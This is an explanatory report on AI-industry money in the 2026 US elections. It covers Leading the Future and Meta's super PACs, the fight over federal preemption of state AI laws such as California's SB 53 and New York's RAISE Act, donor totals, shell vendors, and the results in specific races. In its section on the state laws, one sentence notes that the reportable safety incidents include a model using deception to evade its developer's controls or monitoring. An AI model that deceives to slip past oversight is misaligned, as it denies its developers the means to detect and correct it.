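# Leading the Future, Meta's super PACs and AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

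## What do Leading the Future and Meta want from the 2026 elections?

Leading the Future and Meta's super PACs both object to the AI laws that American states have begun to pass. Leading the Future wants Congress to override those laws with one national standard, while Meta tries to elect state officials who will write friendlier ones. The American AI industry set up both operations in 2025, ahead of the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when voters chose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and most governors and state legislatures. Leading the Future gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for its own committees.

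### Super PACs, advocacy groups and their filings

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. It cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains. Super PACs date from 2010, when federal courts struck down the limits on independent political spending by companies and on contributions to committees that only spend independently. Most of their spending goes to independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mail and text messages that support or oppose a named candidate.

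A 501(c)(4) group is a tax-exempt advocacy organisation. It may lobby freely and do some electoral work, provided that politics is not its main activity, and it does not have to name its donors publicly. Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First Action, each have one. Public First Action keeps its donor list private, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The public knows of a $20 million gift to it from the AI company Anthropic only because Anthropic announced it.

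Where a political group reports its spending depends on the kind of group and the kind of race. Super PACs active in federal races report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and in the last weeks of a campaign they must report large independent expenditures within a day or two. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) used those filings to show that the founders gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each. A 501(c)(4) group files an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The public copy omits donors' names and may appear a year or more after the spending, though the group must still report any independent expenditures in federal races to the FEC. Committees that work on governors' and legislative races generally report to a state agency, such as the Texas Ethics Commission or California's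 secretary of state, and some report to the IRS instead. Each state sets its own forms and deadlines. Since Meta works mostly in state races, a search of FEC records alone can miss much of what it does.

### Two launches in a month

Leading the Future went public on 25 August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), describes a coalition of AI companies and innovators with an agenda "at the federal and state levels". The coalition meant to become the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". According to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*, it planned to support candidates who favour innovation and to resist legislation that could slow the deployment of AI.

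In its mission statement, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, Leading the Future opposes policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States in AI or delay the technology's benefits. It also opposes "those who support that agenda", so the plan included campaigns against individual politicians from the start.

Two consultants, the Republican Zac Moffatt and the Democrat Josh Vlasto, run Leading the Future. They modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as their first states, according to Particle News' *AI backers launch $100 million election drive as Meta forms California PAC*. Fairshake spent about $200 million supporting candidates from both parties in the 2024 elections, CNBC reported, and a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency,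 then became law.

As Leading the Future launched, Meta confirmed its own super PAC for California state politics, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. In September Meta added the American Technology Excellence Project for other states. In a statement published by Quartz, Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president for public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" and called state lawmakers "uniquely positioned" to keep America ahead in technology. Brian Baker, who leads the project, said, "We need state legislators who will champion our tech future." Baker is a Republican strategist whom Mark Zuckerberg hired before the 2024 election to improve his relations with the party. Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic firm, helps manage the project.

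Both operations later divided some of their work by party, so a Democratic candidate can receive help from a committee that supports only Democrats, even though its donors also fund support for Republicans elsewhere.

| Committee | Party or state served | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Both parties, federal and state races | None; it is the parent committee |
| Think Big | Democrats | Leading the Future |
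| American Mission | Republicans | Leading the Future |
| Build American AI | No party; a 501(c)(4) group for issue campaigns | Leading the Future |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Both parties, state races | Meta |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Both parties, California | Meta |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans, beginning in Texas | Meta |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats, beginning in Illinois | Meta |

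Meta and Google also jointly back another super PAC for California's legislative races, WYSU reported.

### The state laws at issue

When Meta launched its second committee, 38 states had already adopted new AI laws in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Quartz. Many of these laws deal with particular uses of AI, such as faked images or government decision-making. The fiercest arguments are about two laws covering companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models: California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, enacted that December.

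The two laws are similar, and both place their heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. When the laws were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described these documents as covering a company's policies for assessing and reducing risk, its security measures and its plans for safe development. The companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that such incidents include a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, as well as events that cause death, injury or loss of property. Neither law requires a company to get a licence or state approval before releasing a model.

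New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. These changes brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supports the final version. But CNBC reported that the group spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had pushed for the stronger version, when he ran for Congress. Vlasto cites the group's support for the RAISE Act as proof that it does not oppose all state laws. The claim is fair, but the group supported the law only after Hochul had removed much of what it disliked.

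### The patchwork argument and its critics

The companies object to separate state rules because an AI developer usually offers the same model in every state. If each state writes its own definitions, deadlines and audits, the developer must either satisfy all of them at once or build to the strictest. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry concludes that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. An early advertisement against Bores similarly warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

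The Trump administration makes much the same case. In a December 2025 executive order, described in the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, it expressed concern that divergent state laws would burden companies with compliance costs and interfere with interstate commerce. Some people who want more regulation also favour national rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines", though they called many of the state efforts "serious work". In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote that AI developers lack clear legal obligations and that a federal framework would provide them.

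Defenders of state laws answer that Congress is slow. When House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out that states had responded to the harms of new technology far sooner than Congress had. The ban would have removed existing state rules without replacing them.

State laws on frontier models also differ less than the complaint about a patchwork implies. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are so alike that a company that has written its safety document for one state has done most of the work for the other. But California generally allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, and other states don't have to copy either law. The complaint is stronger against state AI laws as a whole than against these two, which have drawn the most attention.

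The deepest disagreement is over what states would get in return for giving up their powers. A federal law can set a floor, meaning minimum standards that states may exceed, or a ceiling, meaning a limit on how strict state laws can be. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding federal safety standards and a floor. "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards," they wrote (ARI 2026).

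Few of the people involved reject every possible compromise on preemption. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action and has fought attempts at preemption, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive law, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's House AI commission, said that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing". Leading the Future says that it wants national regulation rather than none. The dispute is therefore largely about how strict the national rules would be, which the slogan "one national standard" leaves open.

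### A national standard or friendlier states

In November 2025, Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, was the public face of the campaign. The network also works in state politics, but seats in Congress are its main goal because a federal law would settle the issue in every state.

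Meta's committees also call state laws a patchwork, but they respond by trying to elect sympathetic state legislators. Doing so in Texas or Illinois can produce fewer or milder laws, though it cannot make the fifty states' laws uniform, and the results would still benefit Meta if Congress never acted. Meta also has interests in state policy that have little to do with frontier models. The stated purposes of the American Technology Excellence Project include giving parents oversight of what their children do online, a popular cause that also suits the company. Meta has supported state laws that require app stores, which Apple and Google run, to check users' ages and obtain parents' consent. These laws add regulation, but it falls largely on Meta's competitors and moves much of the burden away from Facebook and Instagram.

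### Where preemption stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, after a year and a half of attempts, Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders were circulating new language that November. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and President Trump then signed the December executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and his advisers to draft recommendations for Congress. A framework followed in March 2026, and *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, identifies preemption as its underlying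 goal. The framework still left some subjects to the states, including child safety, consumer protection and fraud, according to the law firm Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

Over the following months, the proposals in Congress would have taken less and less power from the states. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to the version of the Roll Call story carried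 by ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it worse than passing no law because it would override so much state law.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act compromised on overriding state law. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented the bill in July as a replacement for a patchwork of fifty states' laws, but the bill overrode state law on only three specific functions, according to the analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. In November, after the elections, Trahan released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support.

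*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a 4 December report in the newsletter Transformer, compared the November revision of the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It reported that none of the three preempts stronger state laws and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". For the FRONTIER Act, this is true only of the November revision, since the July bill did override some state law. A bill that leaves stronger state laws alone can also still displace weaker or conflicting ones. The revision's wording was not final when Trahan published her summary on 19 November, and her release, carried by Targeted News Service, made clear that the full text was still to come.

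All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Steve Scalise, who leads the House Republicans on the floor, said in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Trump can also veto whatever passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter regulation. The threat could just as easily result in no federal AI law, leaving state laws in force.

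## How did Leading the Future spend its money, and what did it win?

Leading the Future spent most of its money in party primaries, where several candidates it backed won nominations for Congress. Its two most expensive federal campaigns achieved much less. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in New York, who lost, but to a Democrat who had sponsored the same AI law. It later spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost her seat.

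### From donors to committees

In a May complaint to the FEC, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed the main gifts to Leading the Future: $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

Those gifts add up to about $125 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study for the investigative group Bellingcat, gives the same total, but that figure is probably $50 million too high. Leading the Future raised just over $50 million in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune, and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It held about $51 million at the end of March. By the end of June it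 had passed on $20 million and held $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, so it can't have raised much in between, and its total is roughly $75 million.

The likely cause is double counting. FEC rules attribute a gift from a firm taxed as a partnership to both the firm and its partners, so the same $50 million can appear under the firm's name and again under the founders' names. The bank balance supports the lower total. By Koltai's count, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, so it would have had more than $70 million left if it had received $125 million. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

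The network claimed in April that its groups had raised a combined total of more than $140 million. That figure may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, which does not publish its donors.

The Brockmans promised $50 million and gave half of it (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). At the end of September 2026, the New York Times reported that Greg Brockman would not give the rest. He told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans for a second $25 million and spoke of "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*) used internal Slack messages to trace the decision to employee pressure. The network lost the promised $25 million but none of the money it already had. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said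 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future gives money to its affiliates, which buy candidate advertisements. It had bought none itself by the end of April. By November it had sent $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. In the first quarter it sent another $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, for governor. WYSU reported that Florida was a centre of the dispute over state AI laws.

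### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's money is hard to trace beyond Think Big and American Mission. Think Big pays almost everything it spends to one company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission does the same with Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. When Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint, the two companies had received about 97 percent of Think Big's spending and 94 percent of American Mission's, over $10.5 million in total. By late October 2026, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

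Federal law requires a super PAC to disclose whom it pays. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that a committee may not use a shell company to hide the firms that do the work. The group's case depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are genuine vendors. It notes that neither has a website and that American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for everything from television advertisements and text messages to banking fees. The group found only one other Summit Ridge client, American Mission Florida. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the group, told The Intercept that the real vendors may not want their names in FEC reports.

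Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions, but it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. The FEC is unlikely to settle the matter soon because it needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. By May it had gone more than a year without four, according to NOTUS, and it still lacked them in late October.

### The method borrowed from Fairshake

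Before the 2024 elections, Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that served as Leading the Future's model, made sure politicians knew how much money it had. It then used the money to punish candidates who opposed the regulation it wanted and to reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept). Crypto committees spent $40.1 million on Ohio's Senate race that year (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*), and the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. They also spent about $10 million each to help two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate races. Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's defeat, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). A defeat like that can make other politicians cautious even if Fairshake spends nothing in their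 races.

The day after Leading the Future launched, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) compared it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) later concluded that AI donors were closely following the crypto industry's model. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, also worked as a strategist for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both groups.

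Leading the Future's advertisements seldom mention AI, just as Fairshake's seldom mentioned crypto. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI industry's super PACs and found that many did not mention AI at all. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both groups. One advertisement for Gober came no closer to mentioning AI than a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Super PACs on the other side of the AI debate also ran advertisements that left AI out.

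The reason is clear from the polls. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 57 percent of voters told NBC News in March that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, yet AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research. An advertisement praising AI would therefore annoy some voters and leave many others indifferent. But when a candidate wins with advertisements about Trump, we learn almost nothing about what voters think of AI policy.

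### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran in the 23 June Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The seat, in the 12th District, is safe for Democrats, so the primary would in practice choose the next representative. Leading the Future made Bores its main target. It had spent over $2.4 million on attack ads by early May and more than $8.1 million by the end of the race. Public First, the rival network with Anthropic's backing, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

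Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million combines what the two networks spent for and against Bores. (Think Big's payments to Lantern coincidentally total the same amount.) If $8.1 million of that was against him, about $13 million was for him, less than the $15 million Stan reported. Rogelberg's total is $27 million because she counted $19 million from several groups that favour AI safety rules, including Public First. By any of these counts, far more AI money was spent for Bores than against him.

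Leading the Future's money may have kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher, who beat him, supported similar policies. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies he saw behind the contest, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

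Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future stepped in, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The timing fits Calvin's account, but Bores also benefited from at least $13 million of spending in his support, so the backlash alone may not explain his rise. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future with his victory. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Vlasto did not claim credit and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

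A more favourable reading for the network is that it cared more about warning other candidates than about the seat itself. White told NPR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would hardly change AI regulation and that the super PACs wanted to send a message to other candidates, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, similarly told Rogelberg that politicians who push for AI regulation without consulting the industry learn that they may become targets. He also thought Public First had failed in its aim of showing that it could elect a champion of regulation.

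It is hard to know whether such a warning worked, because the evidence would be bills that legislators decided not to write. At least one politician, Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, openly attacked AI super PACs and won his state Senate contest the same day Bores lost.

### Primaries in Texas, North Carolina and elsewhere

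WYSU reported that the network had spent $23.5 million by June on dozens of races in states including Texas, Georgia, Illinois and Montana. Many of the candidates it backed were already likely to win. In Massachusetts, for example, Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh, who led his Democratic primary by 15 to 20 points.

Texas offered better opportunities because retirements and a new district map had left several seats without an incumbent. American Mission concentrated on the Republican primaries for those seats. The table shows its spending there as of late February or March, along with a North Carolina race reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

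| Republican candidate | Network's spending | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Texas | About $747,000 | Won the nomination | The Texas Tribune |
| Jessica Steinmann, Texas | About $511,000 | Won the nomination | The Texas Tribune |
| Jace Yarbrough, Texas | Almost $130,000 | Became the nominee when his runoff opponent withdrew | The Texas Tribune |
| Tom Sell, Texas | About $579,000, all for the runoff | Led the first round with 40 percent | The Texas Tribune |
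| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | $509,000, in the primary | Won the nomination, lost in November | White |

Money is more likely to matter in primaries like these than in most general elections, because voters can't choose by party and many know little about the candidates. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, so it may well have helped him. But the network mostly backed people who already agreed with it. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune. He added that new members of Congress may have little influence over policy.

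Buckhout won her primary but lost the general election in a competitive district to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against her, more than Leading the Future had spent on her primary.

### Caution in the general election

After the primaries, the AI networks largely stayed out of close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, so 5 percent of their combined spending would be roughly $3 million. Sledge's finding does not cover the last week of the campaign. Leading the Future's general election spending eventually reached about $10 million, WIRED reported,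 and most of it still went to safe seats.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, another watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He may be right. In a poll of likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate, though Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll. But the Fairshake method is also a reason for caution in November. A group that wants friends in both parties has good reason to avoid the races that decide control of Congress, because backing either side would make enemies on the other.

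Darline Graham, who took over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July, had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. An outside group then attacked Graham in an advertisement that told voters data centres were paying for her campaign. A poll a week before the election had the two candidates tied at 48 percent in a normally safe Republican state.

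Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham over the campaign, including her primary runoff, but Andrews won. The AI money can't fairly be blamed for her defeat, because Democrats took both the House and the Senate that night (Gil, 2026, *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*), and Republicans lost in many places where no AI group had spent anything. Fortune found that most of the Republicans either AI network had supported in the closest races lost. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which suggests that Andrews had chosen a good issue to campaign on.

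### What a win rate measures

Before the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said its money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, every ally who wins is a success, including those who would have won anyway. But the money's effect is how much it changes a candidate's chance of winning. If a candidate in a safe seat has a 99 percent chance without the money, spending can add at most one percentage point.

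Fairshake's 2026 record shows how much the two measures can differ. Its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's side had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent. She calls this a strategy to "back the winners", in which spending small sums in many safe races raises the win rate and rewards friends, while most of the money goes to a few hard contests.

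Leading the Future's wins in safe seats also can't show that its money worked. Rouhandeh found that Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, but Torres won easily in November in a district that White rated solidly Democratic in *Election results*.

Of the $112 million that crypto and AI super PACs had spent on general election races by the morning after the election, $74.7 million went to the losing side. Most of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. Leading the Future had spent far less, so the combined figure is a poor measure of its results.

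Campaign spending may influence the winner even when it doesn't change the result. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that candidates notice who spends on their behalf. He expects politicians to listen to the industry, and perhaps to fear crossing it, because it will presumably spend again. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million.

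## How did Meta spend its money, and how does its strategy differ?

Meta gave its own super PACs $65 million in 2025 and took back $25 million of it in the summer of 2026. Its known spending supported candidates for state office in Texas, Illinois and California, many of them incumbents or running for open seats, while Leading the Future concentrated on Congress and publicly attacked a politician it wanted to defeat.

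### Where the $65 million went

Meta gave its first $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California in July 2025, a month before it announced the committee, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*. The $65 million total does not include the $5 million Meta gave to the committee it shares with Google.

The other $45 million reached the American Technology Excellence Project on 24 September 2025, the day after its launch. The date comes from ProPublica's *California*, part of a database of political groups that file with the IRS. That single gift was as large as the total that ProPublica's *527 Explorer* lists for the Democratic Party's national committee for state legislative elections.

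The American Technology Excellence Project then passed some of the money to its two partisan affiliates. By the end of March 2026, the Republican and Democratic affiliates had each received $2.75 million, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow* respectively. Early coverage of the Illinois primaries put the Democratic group's funding at only $750,000. Both figures are probably right, because the parent committee made two payments of about $2 million on 17 February, and one of those plus $750,000 comes to $2.75 million.

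Both affiliates spent slowly. By 31 March, Forge the Future had spent $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow $694,332, for a total of about $2.1 million of their combined $5.5 million. That $5.5 million came out of the original $45 million, so adding it to Meta's $65 million would count it twice.

State filings can describe the same money differently. Forge the Future told Texas regulators that it had received $1.365 million from Meta in February, Waltens reported for the conservative news site Texas Scorecard. That is about half of what it reported to the IRS for the quarter and almost exactly what it spent. The Texas report probably covered only the money for Texas races, and it named Meta as the donor although the money seems to have come through the parent committee.

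### Races in Texas, Illinois and California

The table shows the largest known sums. The Texas figures are from Waltens, and the Illinois figures are from *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, which covers only the early part of that campaign. The California figure is from *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), a Daily Beast article that relays New York Times reporting.

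| State | Candidate | Office | Spending by Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Kelly Hancock, Republican | Comptroller | About $495,000 |
| Texas | Trent Ashby, Republican | State Senate | About $194,000 |
| Texas | David Cook, Republican | State Senate | About $174,000 |
| Texas | Brett Ligon, Republican | State Senate | About $152,000 |
| Texas | Eight Republican incumbents | State House | About $9,000 to $38,000 each |
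| Illinois | Paul Kendrick, Democrat | State House | About $142,000 |
| Illinois | Adam Braun, Democrat | State House | About $106,000 |
| Illinois | Aja Kearney, Democrat | State House | About $49,000 |
| Illinois | Jaime Andrade, Democratic incumbent | State House | About $43,000 |
| California | Xavier Becerra, Democrat | Governor | About $1.2 million |

In Texas, Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million before the March primaries. The largest share, almost 40 percent, was spent on Hancock, the acting comptroller. The comptroller is the state's chief tax collector and decides which data centres qualify for a sales tax exemption, so the office matters to Meta, which owns several. Hancock lost the nomination to Don Huffines, a former state senator. The three Senate candidates were all seeking open seats.

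Nearly all the Texas money went through FP1 Strategies, a political consulting firm in Virginia, and paid for digital advertisements, mail and phone calls. That makes it easier to trace than the money Leading the Future's affiliates paid to their two Delaware companies.

Meta's choice of candidates in Illinois is harder to explain. It had said that it wanted to elect people who "embrace AI development", yet several of the four it backed there had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centres. Meta may have thought their opponents would be worse, since the realistic alternative to one Democrat in a safely Democratic district is another, who may want even more regulation. Or it may have wanted a hearing from people who were likely to win. Either way, Meta does not seem to have been building a group of committed allies, which was Leading the Future's stated aim in Congress.

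Becerra is another candidate Meta had little reason to see as a natural ally. As California's attorney general, he went to court in 2019 to make Facebook answer subpoenas in a privacy investigation. By October 2026 he was the Democratic nominee for governor in a state where Republicans had not won a statewide election since 2006, so any support after the primary was more likely to earn goodwill than to decide the race.

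Meta's side did well in California's legislative elections. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* that at least nine Democrats with business support won. They included Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city council member who won an Assembly seat with help from a Meta-funded committee. Holtzclaw (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley PACs’ $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* that almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology super PACs won. But other companies and wealthy investors also paid for those campaigns, so Meta can't take credit for all the victories.

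These results look very different from the federal ones, which Public First called "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. One reason is that the California money often supported a moderate Democrat against a more progressive one, so the national swing towards Democrats that hurt Leading the Future's Republicans could not hurt these candidates. In a legislative race with little news coverage, voters may also have learned most of what they knew about either candidate from mail and advertising.

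### Why state offices suit Meta

Election law does not explain Meta's preference for state races. Companies cannot donate to federal candidates, as Meta points out on its political engagement page, but Meta could have given to a super PAC that works on federal races, as Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity did through Leading the Future.

State races are much cheaper than congressional races. Forge the Future spent about $1.2 million supporting twelve candidates in Texas, while Leading the Future spent more than six times as much against Alex Bores alone. American Mission spent at least twice as much on Chris Gober's congressional primary as Meta spent on all its early advertising for the four Illinois candidates. A few large advertising purchases also stand out more in a state legislative race. In California, an individual can give a legislative candidate no more than $5,900 per election,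 but independent expenditures have no limit (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*).

State legislatures also pass more laws that affect technology companies. When Meta launched its national committee, spokeswoman Rachel Holland said states had introduced 1,100 technology bills that year, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Axios noted that bills often pass much more easily in statehouses than in Congress, where gridlock already helps companies that want to avoid regulation.

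Many state decisions that affect Meta have little to do with how it builds AI models. Illinois lawmakers were preparing to consider a tax on social media platforms, a two-year halt to tax incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms that serve content to minors. Any of these could cost Meta money even if Congress overrode every state law on frontier models.

Data centres may be Meta's strongest motive. Meta says it is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI development and infrastructure. It needs land, power, water and favourable tax treatment for the buildings, and state and local governments control much of that. In Texas, where Meta owns AI data centre campuses, officials have clashed over whether the state's water shortage justifies regulating their construction. The Texas Tribune reported that the leaders of both chambers had made this a priority for the 2027 session,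 so the legislators Meta supported in March 2026 could be voting on it within a year. Anastasakos also reported that Meta's committees were particularly active in states considering AI laws or bans on new data centres.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that data centres were the main reason for any particular donation. Meta has not published a list of what it wants from the Texas legislature, and it describes its aims there in broad terms, as innovation and economic development.

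Meta also favors people already in office in its other political giving. In August 2025, the company gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 state legislators from both parties. Its separate federal committee, Meta PAC, gave $663,200 directly to 148 current members of Congress from 2021 to 2026, split almost evenly between the parties, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. No member received more than $15,000. The $65 million for the super PACs was about a hundred times the committee's total.

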